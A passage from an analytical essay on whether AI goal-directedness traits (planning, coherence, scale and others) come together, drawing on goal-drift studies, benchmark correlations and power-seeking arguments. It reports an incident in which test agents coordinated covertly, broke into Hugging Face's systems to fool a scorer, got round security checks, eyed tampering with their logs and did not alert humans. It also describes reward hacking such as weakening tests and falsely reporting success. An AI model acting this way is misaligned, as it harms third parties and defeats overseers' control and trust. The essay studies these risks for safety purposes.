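| finds new ways to bring about X | a want that the new instruction did not remove |

The test would miss a system that wanted approval, because such a system would pursue X when asked for X and Y when asked for Y, and so would appear to have no fixed want. Wanting approval is close to the kind of want that Christiano expects. To detect it, researchers would need a task that a system could seem to have done without doing it.

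### Longer tasks since 2023

AI systems can now do much longer tasks than they could when Soares wrote. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizons, the standard measure of how long a task AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

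METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, over 270 times as long. METR's tasks don't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

If success at long tasks brought fixed wants with it, this growth should have made them easier to find. It is a weaker test of Soares's argument, which is about obstacles rather than length, because METR's tasks are fairly tidy. METR rated its original tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", features that make real work less predictable than a test. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

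Much of the pattern in METR's results can also be explained without mentioning wants. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) treats a long task as a sequence of steps, and the model has some chance of failing at each one. This reproduces the correlation between different models' successes, which METR's original analysis did not capture.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested something closer to what Soares had in mind. Coding agents had to develop one piece of software over 5 to 15 steps, each building on code the agent had already written. Nine leading models often passed single steps but rarely finished a whole task. Ordinary errors could explain this, since even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task.

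Errors of that kind don't explain how the agents failed. The agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. An agent that stubbornly pursued working software would have looked harder for faults. The result doesn't distinguish between an agent that wanted to appear finished and one that sincerely misjudged its own code, since either might stop at this point.

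### What persists when the target changes

Two studies come close to testing what happens when the target changes. In one, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents worked towards a temporary goal and then had to return to the main goal in their instructions. Every agent except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the main goal. Persuasion could also cause drift, and an email arguing that the agent could help pension funds by putting profit ahead of cutting emissions worked better than a blunt demand.

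*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a similar set-up with newer models. The instructions told each agent to minimise emissions until it noticed that a threshold had been passed, and then to maximise profit. Most of the models recognised the new goal but didn't stick to it. Among the models tested with 32 steps of the earlier goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting within ten steps of the switch.

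What persists looks more like a habit than a desire. Drift was worse after 32 steps of the old goal than after 16, just as rats on some schedules become less sensitive to outcomes with longer training. There is no obvious reason for a desire to cut emissions to grow with the number of steps. In the 2025 study, agents also drifted more by failing to act than by acting, whereas an agent that still wanted the old outcome would presumably keep working for it. The study's explanation is that the agent has to do something very different from the actions already in its context, the text it can see as it works.

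The newer models' failure resembles goal neglect in people, in which someone can state a rule but doesn't follow it. Among the older agents, however, those that had drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal when asked at the end.

*Inherited Goal Drift* also includes a "Goal Reversal Test", which replaces the goal in the agent's instructions. GPT and Gemini models were much better at adopting the new goal than standard Qwen and Claude models. This is some evidence against a single bundle of traits, since Claude models are among the best at long tasks, and one might expect models that are good at long tasks to be good at changing direction too.

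None of these experiments shows that a model has a goal it would carry into a new task. The old goal remained in the agent's context throughout, so that text may have caused the drift, rather than anything lasting in the model.

Models carry some dispositions from one prompt to the next. A model that refuses to help build a bomb will usually refuse no matter what goal its prompt sets, and a rule of conduct can be a final goal. This is a problem for the idea that a prompt controls everything a model wants. But refusing is very simple, and it gives little evidence of Soares's kind of wanting, which requires finding new routes to a target.

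### Selection for agency

Ngo expected the traits to depend on what developers select for. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that agency is a set of capabilities that training has to develop, rather than something that simply emerges from high intelligence. He could imagine language models that answer questions no human can but have none of his six traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does very useful thinking but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

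He supports this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. To humans, understanding the world and acting on it seem closely linked because evolution selected our ancestors for acting. If the link is an accident of that history, AI might learn to do science before it acquires anything like human desires.

But Ngo also gives reasons to expect selection for agency. Humans developed general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and developers may have to train AI the same way. In a complex environment, agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better. Competition strengthens this selection, because an agent with rivals benefits from adapting its plans quickly and looking further ahead than they do. Ngo is less sure about the overall effect of putting many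 agents together, since in humans it also produced altruism.

Ngo expects economic pressure to favour the most agentic version of AGI, even if developers could build it in several ways, because that version would be the most useful. The broader a task is, the more valuable it is for a system to work out its own methods. For example, a system that tries to help its users understand the world may be worth more than one that just answers their questions accurately. Ngo thinks most safety researchers would rather start with less agentic systems and use them to help align the later ones.

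Soares expects the traits to arrive together because he thinks success at long tasks inherently involves wanting, while Ngo expects them to arrive together when developers select for them together. On Ngo's view, a system could have some of the traits without the others. For example, customers who pay for month-long software projects give developers a reason to improve planning, flexibility and coherence over time, but much less reason to make a system care about what happens after the project ends.

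*Before They Can Solve* (2026) might seem to count against the idea that training has to add agency. It measured base models with short tests built from records of coding agents at work, then compared the results with the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training. The rank correlation reached 0.96 for the best test. Tests made from self-contained coding problems didn't reproduce the ranking, so the base models apparently differed in something more specific than the ability to write code.

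A rank correlation depends only on order, though. If three base models score 5, 10 and 15 and training raises their scores to 55, 60 and 65, the rank correlation is 1, even though training supplied most of the final ability. The result shows that a base model's potential is visible early, but not that the model already plans or sticks to goals before it's trained to.

### Abilities that rise together

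Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), looked for simple abilities that underlie success at long tasks. They suggested persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and built short artificial tests of each. Scores on a test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and scores on three other tests correlated with them at more than 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps strongly predicted results on many tests that take hundreds of steps.

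The correlation of 0.95 is hard to interpret unless it was measured across many models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true one from about 0.80 to 0.99. With five, the range is about 0.42 to nearly 1. Trying several tests and reporting the best one also tends to inflate the figure. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary and want to test more models. They say their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

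*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) shows how small these samples can be. It reports rank correlations as high as 1.00 between benchmark scores and models' progress on long tasks, from panels of five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any fixed ranking, so a random ranking would do that well one time in 24. Because the paper compares many benchmarks, some of its high correlations could be due to chance.

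Larger datasets also show abilities rising together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model that does well at mathematics, for instance, will usually do well at coding too.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive weights in it, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works as a measure of general capability.

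The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weights to tests of agent tasks, such as doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. A low score means that a model is worse at agent tasks, relative to mathematics and vision, than other models of similar general capability, though it may still be a good agent.

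This is weak evidence that skill as an agent can vary separately from general capability. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is. Other analyses have differed on the number of components. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

### Why the correlations don't show that the traits are inseparable

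Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

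Time alone can create a high correlation. Suppose that developers release two models a year, and that these are their scores for planning and flexibility:

| Year | Model | Planning | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | B | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | D | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | E | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | F | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the better planner is the less flexible model, but across all six models, planning and flexibility correlate at 0.92 because developers improved both every year. Epoch AI similarly warns about its own data that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

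Models from the same year are also less independent than they look, because developers use similar designs, training text and methods of further training. Car makers put both powerful engines and comfortable seats into their expensive models, so power and comfort correlate across cars, even though a slow car could have comfortable seats. Krakauer (2026) makes the related point in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities rather than the number of them. Adding AlphaGo to a sample of AI models would weaken such correlations, since it was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else.

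The benchmarks also measure skills, while some of Ngo's traits concern how a system chooses. *PACE* (2026) sorts the capabilities behind success as an agent into 11 categories, including planning, error recovery and following instructions, and argues that cheaper tests that don't involve running an agent already measure them. None of the 11 corresponds to scale or to choosing by outcomes, so even a perfect correlation among them would not show whether a system cares about what happens next year.

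Following one model through training avoids the problem of comparing different models, and it shows that the traits can arrive at different times. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model that chose well according to its preferences long before it could report them. The small models in *The Hot Mess of AI* learned the right target before they could reach it reliably.

A more direct experiment would start with three copies of one base model. Researchers could train the first to answer single questions, the second to complete long tasks with a reward only for the result, and the third to do the same long tasks with a rating for each step. They would then change each copy's target halfway through a new task and block its usual route. If Soares's critics are right about feedback on single steps, the third copy could become as good at long tasks as the second while giving up the old target more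 easily. If the second and third copies were equally slow to give up the old target, that would be much stronger evidence of a real connection between long tasks and fixed goals than any correlation across existing models.

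## Which traits matter for risk

A developer who could produce some of the traits without the others would need to know which ones make an AI dangerous. *AGI safety from first principles* describes three ways AIs could gain a lot of power. They could seek it as a means to something else, seek it for its own sake, or get it without trying, for instance because people hand it to them. Most of the debate has been about AIs seeking power as a means to something else.

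### The argument for seeking power as a means

Suppose an AI runs a vaccine factory with the goal of producing as many doses as possible. The argument that the AI would seek and gain power has roughly seven premises.

| Premise | In the factory | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses actions by their outcomes | it does whatever leads to the most doses | consequentialism |
| Power would help enough to be worth the trouble | owning its suppliers would raise output for years | scale, and a goal that power serves |
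| The AI considers plans for gaining power | it looks beyond the production schedule to borrowing and lobbying | planning |
| It sees its own operation as a means | it predicts fewer doses if someone replaces it | self-awareness |
| It sticks to the plan | it is still buying suppliers next year | coherence |
| It gets round obstacles | if one bank refuses a loan, it tries another | flexibility |
| It is good enough to succeed | it outwits the people who try to stop it | capability, which is not one of the traits |

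Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. For example, owning the suppliers could be useful for making vaccines even if the AI only ever adjusted the temperature of the vats. The traits are needed to get from the first claim to the second.

Taking away self-awareness weakens the argument only partly. If the AI's model of the factory leaves out the AI itself, the AI has no reason to resist being switched off, because it predicts the same output either way. But it would still try to acquire suppliers, because it can work out that owning them leads to more doses.

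Consequentialism is harder to do without. If the AI follows its purchasing rules whatever the results, the usefulness of power gives it no reason to seek any, but the AI is also less competent. In a September 2021 text chat, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether a mind could have something like obedience as its goal. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks it is extremely hard to make advanced AI safe, replied that even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. A rulebook that worked as well as pursuing the goal directly would need an unmanageable number of rules. Jaan Tallinn added that people often prefer rule-followers despite their lower competence, because they are easier to trust.

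An AI that doesn't plan can't discover a new route to power, but it might seek power out of habit. If training often rewarded it for acquiring resources, it could come to value acquiring them. Similarly, Ngo argues that evolution gave people a direct drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning that power is useful.

Scale matters because an AI usually needs time to benefit from gaining power. Suppose access to another computer system would halve the time an AI needs for the rest of its job. If getting access takes two hours, doing so saves time only when more than four hours of work remain. A more capable AI that could get access in two minutes would save time on any job with more than four minutes left. A short horizon therefore gives less protection as AI becomes more capable.

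Coherence and flexibility have more effect on how far an AI gets than on whether it starts. An inflexible AI might give up on buying a supplier when the first bank refuses a loan, and an incoherent one might buy the supplier and then neglect it. Both could do damage, but taking over anything people are defending requires persisting and changing methods when they fight back.

### Four views of where the danger lies

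Ngo calls scale a "crucial" trait for AIs that act in the real world. He thinks even superintelligent AIs might care less about large-scale goals than humans do. He treats the content of the goal separately.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concentrates on systems that combine three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
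- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to.

Agentic planning covers Ngo's planning and most of his consequentialism, and carrying out a plan takes some coherence and flexibility. Strategic awareness overlaps with self-awareness but also requires a good understanding of politics, money and computers. None of the three properties corresponds to scale, the reach of a system's goals. Scale matters later in Carlsmith's argument, when he claims that systems with these properties that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use.

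The three properties appear in only the first of Carlsmith's six premises. The others are that people will have strong incentives to build these systems, that safe ones will be harder to build, that some systems will seek power and do enormous damage, that this will go as far as permanently disempowering humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the earlier ones. If each had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, there would be a 26% chance that all six were true. Carlsmith also warns that unclear concepts such as "agentic planning" are among the most likely reasons for arguments like his to be misleading.

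Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger comes from a strong enough search for plans that work, and that it doesn't much matter what carries out the search. He suggested thinking of an AI whose goal is more paperclips as a faulty time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind and no model of itself, but its output could kill its programmers if killing them would lead to more paperclips.

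Ngo asked about a system that writes plans for humans to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence is designing nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. His reply is convincing for a plan that nobody can evaluate, but less convincing for a plan to buy up suppliers, which the factory's owners could read and reject.

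Ngo then suggested a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and thought a plan that would harm its readers in an imaginary situation might also harm them in reality. Someone could also describe the actual world to the planner as a hypothetical problem, which would make it as dangerous as any other planner without changing anything inside it.

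On this view, the AI needs only planning and consequentialism, though both must be very strong. The people who use its plans supply the other traits by keeping the project going, dealing with obstacles and deciding which problem to describe.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how strong an AI's search has to be before the AI is useful. Ngo agreed that arbitrarily capable AIs would be very hard to align. But he hoped that weaker ones could help with safety research first, while they still lacked long-term memory, self-awareness or lasting motivation because nobody had trained them to have these traits. Yudkowsky doubted that such gaps would last. He said that a system that is very good at driving red cars can't be far from one that drives blue cars, even if it has never driven a blue one. He also thought an AI weak enough to be safe might not be able to do anything useful.

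If Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory is right, accidents are a more likely danger than takeovers. But a takeover would not require every run of a model to be coherent. If a company runs a model 1,000 times and 1% of the runs consistently pursue some harmful goal for long enough, 10 runs are dangerous, even if the model looks incoherent on average.

### Lowering one trait

If the argument for risk assumes an AI has several traits, lowering one of them might be enough to make the AI safe. Ngo wrote in 2020 that unclear concepts had held back work on making AIs less agentic. Proposals for lowering particular traits do exist, but each has a drawback.

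Myopic training targets the trait of scale by rewarding each step only for its immediate result, so the AI doesn't learn to take actions whose benefits come later. Suppose a coding agent has two steps. It can write honest code at both steps and earn 3 points each time, or it can weaken the tests at the first step for no points and then earn 10 points for code that doesn't work. Ordinary training favours cheating because it earns 10 points in total instead of 6, but myopic training favours honest code because the first step of cheating earns 0 points instead of 3.

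The drawback is that the agent also won't learn to spend its first step on something useful that earns nothing at the time, such as a careful design. A variant called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") tries to fix this by having an overseer rate each step by how good an idea it seems for the long run, as with the hourly ratings for a six-month project. The overseer does the long-term thinking, so the agent can't learn a strategy whose benefits the overseer doesn't see.

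A developer could also limit how much of the past an AI can consider. Yudkowsky thought this was a sensible precaution but saw several ways it could fail. Information about earlier events can still reach the AI through anything those events affected. The AI may also exceed the limit, and he recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that later handled about 4,000. Ngo expected that developers could get a similar effect by training agents in environments where a long attention span was no use.

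Quantilisation weakens the search. A quantiliser starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q rather than choosing the plan with the highest score. This can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range. If one in a million ordinary plans would be catastrophic and q is 1%, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most 1 in 10,000. However, the quantiliser will rarely find anything much better than a good human plan. The risk also grows with repeated use, and after 1,000 independent choices the chance of at least one catastrophe could be nearly 10%.

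People using a quantiliser could easily undo its protection by running it many times and keeping the plan with the highest score. This would restore the strong search, even though the quantiliser itself would be working as designed. The best plan from 1,000 runs would typically score about as high as the best of 100,000 ordinary plans. If the catastrophic plans were also the ones with the highest scores, the chance of ending up with one would rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 10.

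The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed going further, with a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. It would therefore have no reason to seek power, but it could still answer questions about medicine or predict whether another AI's plan would cause harm.

One drawback is that science involves more than prediction. As Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo, designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses, which is a kind of planning. He thought an AI would be less dangerous if it only interpreted data it had no part in producing, but he couldn't see how that alone would protect the world from other AIs.

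A simple program could also turn a good predictor into an agent. It could generate 1,000 possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to make the company richer, carry out the best one, and repeat. The loop plans, chooses by outcomes and adapts to what happens, even though the predictor has no goals. Eric Drexler has suggested that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services instead of one general agent, but someone could also produce an agent by connecting those services. Developers therefore have to control what people build around a model as well as show that the model lacks a trait.

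### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. The main public accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for METR.

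Each agent had a small task in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which was to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a short piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another through a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

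Most of the agents already had their flags, because they had worked out how the test generated them. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack did not improve their scores.

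The incident shows that a bounded task does not guarantee bounded behaviour. It is less clear that it confirms the argument from modest goals, in which an AI that almost certainly has its coffee keeps ordering more to be slightly surer. These agents expected to fail. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents behind most of the activity could also do an enormous amount of reasoning, and many ran for days, which gave them time to benefit from new access. The incident is therefore better evidence about goals that an agent can't reach and won't abandon than about goals it has nearly achieved.

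Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| seeing what they could find | 44 |
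| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details look like a case of instrumental convergence, because such access would help with almost any task. But the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

Habit may also have played a part. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded this probing. An agent may therefore have broken into systems partly because doing so had worked before. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Researchers could check for habit with a devaluation test, in which they tell an agent halfway through that its task no longer counts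 and see whether it keeps looking for ways into other systems.

At least one agent weighed outcomes carefully. It had prepared a way to interfere with the scorer, but deleted it after estimating that using it would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% or greater chance of ruining its submission. This is quite good evidence of consequentialism, although it rests on the agent's written reasoning, which may not have controlled its choice.

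The agents were flexible, and as a group they planned a good deal. They divided the work, assigned tasks and switched methods when old ones failed. They were more short-sighted in trying to avoid detection. In the examples Wijk and colleagues saw, agents mostly got around whichever security check was blocking their next move.

The agents also showed self-awareness by reasoning about their remaining budgets, the records of their actions and what would happen after their runs ended. At least 20% of agents in the main dataset were interested in tampering with those records, but they didn't seem concerned that a scorer with the full record could also read their reasoning.

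The agents knew that their runs could end, but several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. Some reasoned that they were going to fail anyway and so had little to lose. This fits the theory behind instrumental convergence, which holds that survival matters only as far as it helps achieve the goal. It also shows that agents can seek access to other systems without putting their own survival first.

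These sacrifices are also relevant to scale, because the agents were trying to affect what happened after their own runs ended. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Neither account shows an agent caring about the world beyond the test and the other agents over months or years.

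Coherence is the hardest trait to judge in this incident. Individual agents drifted from their own tasks to the group's projects, and one remarked that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The group wasn't fully united either, as agents ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. Yet together they got much further than one agent probably could have. Sohl-Dickstein's contrast between accidents and the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal doesn't quite cover this case, because a loosely organised group did deliberate harm without a single stable aim.

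Rules of conduct restrained the agents only a little. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative, but the break-in continued. A second agent stopped because it doubted it had permission, then resumed when another told it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

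Neither account isolates the effect of a single trait, because nobody ran the same agents with one trait removed. The METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and say that it made mistakes. But OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. If the surroundings matter that much, knowing a model's traits is not enough to predict what it will do.

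### Harm that needs few of the traits

An AI can become powerful without seeking power. Ngo imagines one that trades shares extremely well without understanding how this affects society. It is designed to accumulate wealth, but it needn't want wealth or represent what wealth can do. Similarly, a government might let a model allocate hospital budgets because it forecasts better than the officials do. After ten years, perhaps nobody will remember how to do the job without it. The model could have almost none of the six traits and still be very hard to remove.

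An AI that wants power for its own sake may not need many of the traits either. Ngo notes that it wouldn't have to work out that power is useful, so it could seek power with much less planning than the vaccine factory's AI would need.

Ordinary errors, with no aim behind them, can also do great harm if a system controls enough. A program that makes 10,000 decisions a day about a city's water supply and gets 0.1% of them wrong at random will make 10 mistakes a day. If every pharmacy chain in a country uses the same model to order insulin, and the model underestimates demand, they will all run short in the same week. Making these systems plan less or give less weight to the distant future would do nothing to prevent such errors. Limiting how much each system controls, and keeping people available who can take over, would help more.

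## Whether one number can stand for goal-directedness

A regulator with time to inspect only one of two AI systems might want to choose the more goal-directed one, but comparing their trait profiles often won't show which that is. Profiles rank one system above another only if it scores at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. This partial ordering leaves some pairs unranked. A scalar measure ranks all systems by a single number for goal-directedness, including those pairs, and the extra rankings need a justification.

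Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems, which form six pairs, and only three of those pairs have a clear order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on all four properties, and Waymo scores at least as high as AlphaGo on all four. But Waymo scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality. Adding up the levels gives Waymo 14 and Claude 13, but weighting generality more than twice as heavily as each of the other properties would reverse that order.

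Longer lists of traits leave more pairs of systems unranked, because a system can't rank above another if it scores lower on any trait. If six traits were unrelated and there were no ties, the system that scored higher on the first trait would also score higher on the other five only one time in 32.

### Adding up scores

Suppose a rater scores two systems from 0 to 4 on each of Ngo's six traits. System X gets 0 on scale and 4 on the other five, so it is extremely capable but indifferent to anything distant. System Y gets 3 on all six.

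| | System X | System Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | neither |
| Sum | 20 | 18 | X |
| Product | 0 | 729 | Y |
| Sum of square roots | 10 | about 10.4 | Y |

The sum and the product give different results because X scores zero on one trait. High scores on the other traits can make up for that in a sum, but a single zero makes the whole product zero.

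The last row is a bigger problem for adding scores. Taking square roots turns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1, about 1.41, about 1.73 and 2. Every system keeps its rank on every trait, but Y's total is now higher than X's. If the original scores meant only that a 4 is more than a 3 and a 3 is more than a 2, the new scores carry the same information. In that case, X's lead of 20 to 18 came from the numbers chosen for the scale, not from anything the rater observed about the systems.

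Products have a similar weakness. Taking square roots doesn't change which product is larger, but changing the scale can. If the scale ran from 3 to 7 instead of 0 to 4, the products would be 50,421 for X and 46,656 for Y, and X would rank higher. A ranking that is the same on every trait doesn't change under any such relabelling, as long as higher scores stay higher.

To justify adding scores, a rater has to know that the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 0 to 1. The rater also has to know that more of one trait can make up for less of another, and how much is needed. Raters rarely have this information, but they might get it in several ways.

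### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) makes fun of the idea that comparing systems overall is meaningless. The paper, dated April Fools' Day, offers seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. The second is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any future machine will be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others.

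The parody's argument is obviously absurd, since a cargo ship is larger than a person. But the ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier, so the partial ordering ranks the pair without anyone choosing a metric. The parody refutes the step from "there are many dimensions" to "no comparison makes sense", without showing that every comparison makes sense. Garfinkel and colleagues mention lamp posts as machines that exceed human size in a narrow dimension, and it is much less clear that a lamp post is larger than a sumo wrestler.

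Ngo cited the parody when Daniel Filan, who co-wrote it, interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Filan asked whether intelligence is a quantity that one can have more or less of, and Ngo called this "a good first approximation". His first reason was that people harnessed energy on a huge scale during the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it, so a precise concept of intelligence may also come later. His second reason, which he considered more robust, was that bigger or faster brains seem to get better at many things at once.

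Ngo was talking about intelligence, and neither reason transfers easily to goal-directedness. Making a system faster would probably improve its planning, but there is no obvious reason it would make the system care about the next century. In the energy analogy, physicists can treat heat and motion as amounts of one thing because a fixed amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat, but nobody has found a similar exchange rate between planning and scale.

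### When a common factor is enough

A single number could still be useful if the traits mostly rise and fall together. People's executive functions correlate moderately, and one component captured about half the variation in AI benchmark scores, so a common factor in goal-directedness is plausible.

Suppose that each pair of Ngo's six traits correlated at .5 across AI systems, and that the scores were normally distributed. One factor would then account for about 58% of the variation. Given two random systems, the one with the higher total would also be higher on any particular trait about 78% of the time, so the total would be a decent first approximation. But in about 71% of pairs, the system with the higher total would be lower on at least one trait. Even if the traits correlated at .9, this would happen in about a third of pairs.

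Whether hidden reversals matter depends on what the number is for. A number that hides many of them could still be good enough for studying broad trends in AI, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular system with a power station.

A common factor also describes a population, so it can fail to describe a system built to be an exception. Myopic training, for instance, tries to lower scale while leaving the other traits alone. If it worked perfectly, it might produce system X. A regulator who knew only X's total would wrongly guess, based on other systems, that X cared a good deal about the distant future. This limitation is serious because developers who make a system safer by removing one trait deliberately break the correlation.

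### Letting a purpose set the weights

A second way to justify a single number is to choose something for it to predict. For example, an insurer might cover losses from AI shopping agents that keep buying things after their users cancel. It could score 500 agents on six traits, record how much money each one loses, and fit a formula that combines the scores into one number, the predicted loss.

This solves the problem of adding up scores, because money supplies a common unit. If agents that score 3 for coherence lose $10 more than agents that score 2, and agents that score 4 lose another $200, the two steps are not equal. Researchers can also use the data to work out how much more flexibility does as much damage as one more point of planning, so they don't have to assume that the six traits deserve equal weight.

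The result measures expected loss rather than goal-directedness, and a different purpose could reverse the ranking. X might well be worse than Y for the insurer, since an agent with only short-term goals can still run up a large bill in an afternoon. If the worry is a system that gradually gathers influence over decades, Y looks worse, because doing so wouldn't serve X's short-term goals. A regulator studying slow power-seeking would therefore need different weights from the insurer's.

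The purpose also determines whether a missing trait should bring the whole score down. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, discusses this problem for general intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored AI models on ten cognitive abilities and averaged the results, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. Fourati objects that an average lets outstanding mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He instead uses the generalised mean of the n scores:

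M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight.

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Averaged over p from −1 to 1 |
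|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories. If that score rose to 30, the ordinary average would increase by only 3 points, to 61, even though a model that can remember some of what it learns is very different from one that can't.

The stricter means have their own problems. A geometric mean should be 0 if any score is 0, but GPT-5 gets 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A replacement a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled the result. His preferred score averages over the whole range of p, but the choice of range is also a judgement about how far strengths should make up for weaknesses. He points out that versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since the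 same percentage needn't mean the same thing on different tests.

No value of p is right for every purpose. If a harm requires all six traits, as slow power-seeking roughly does, a zero on any one of them should bring the score close to zero. If each trait can do damage on its own, a sum makes more sense.

### Defining the quantity directly

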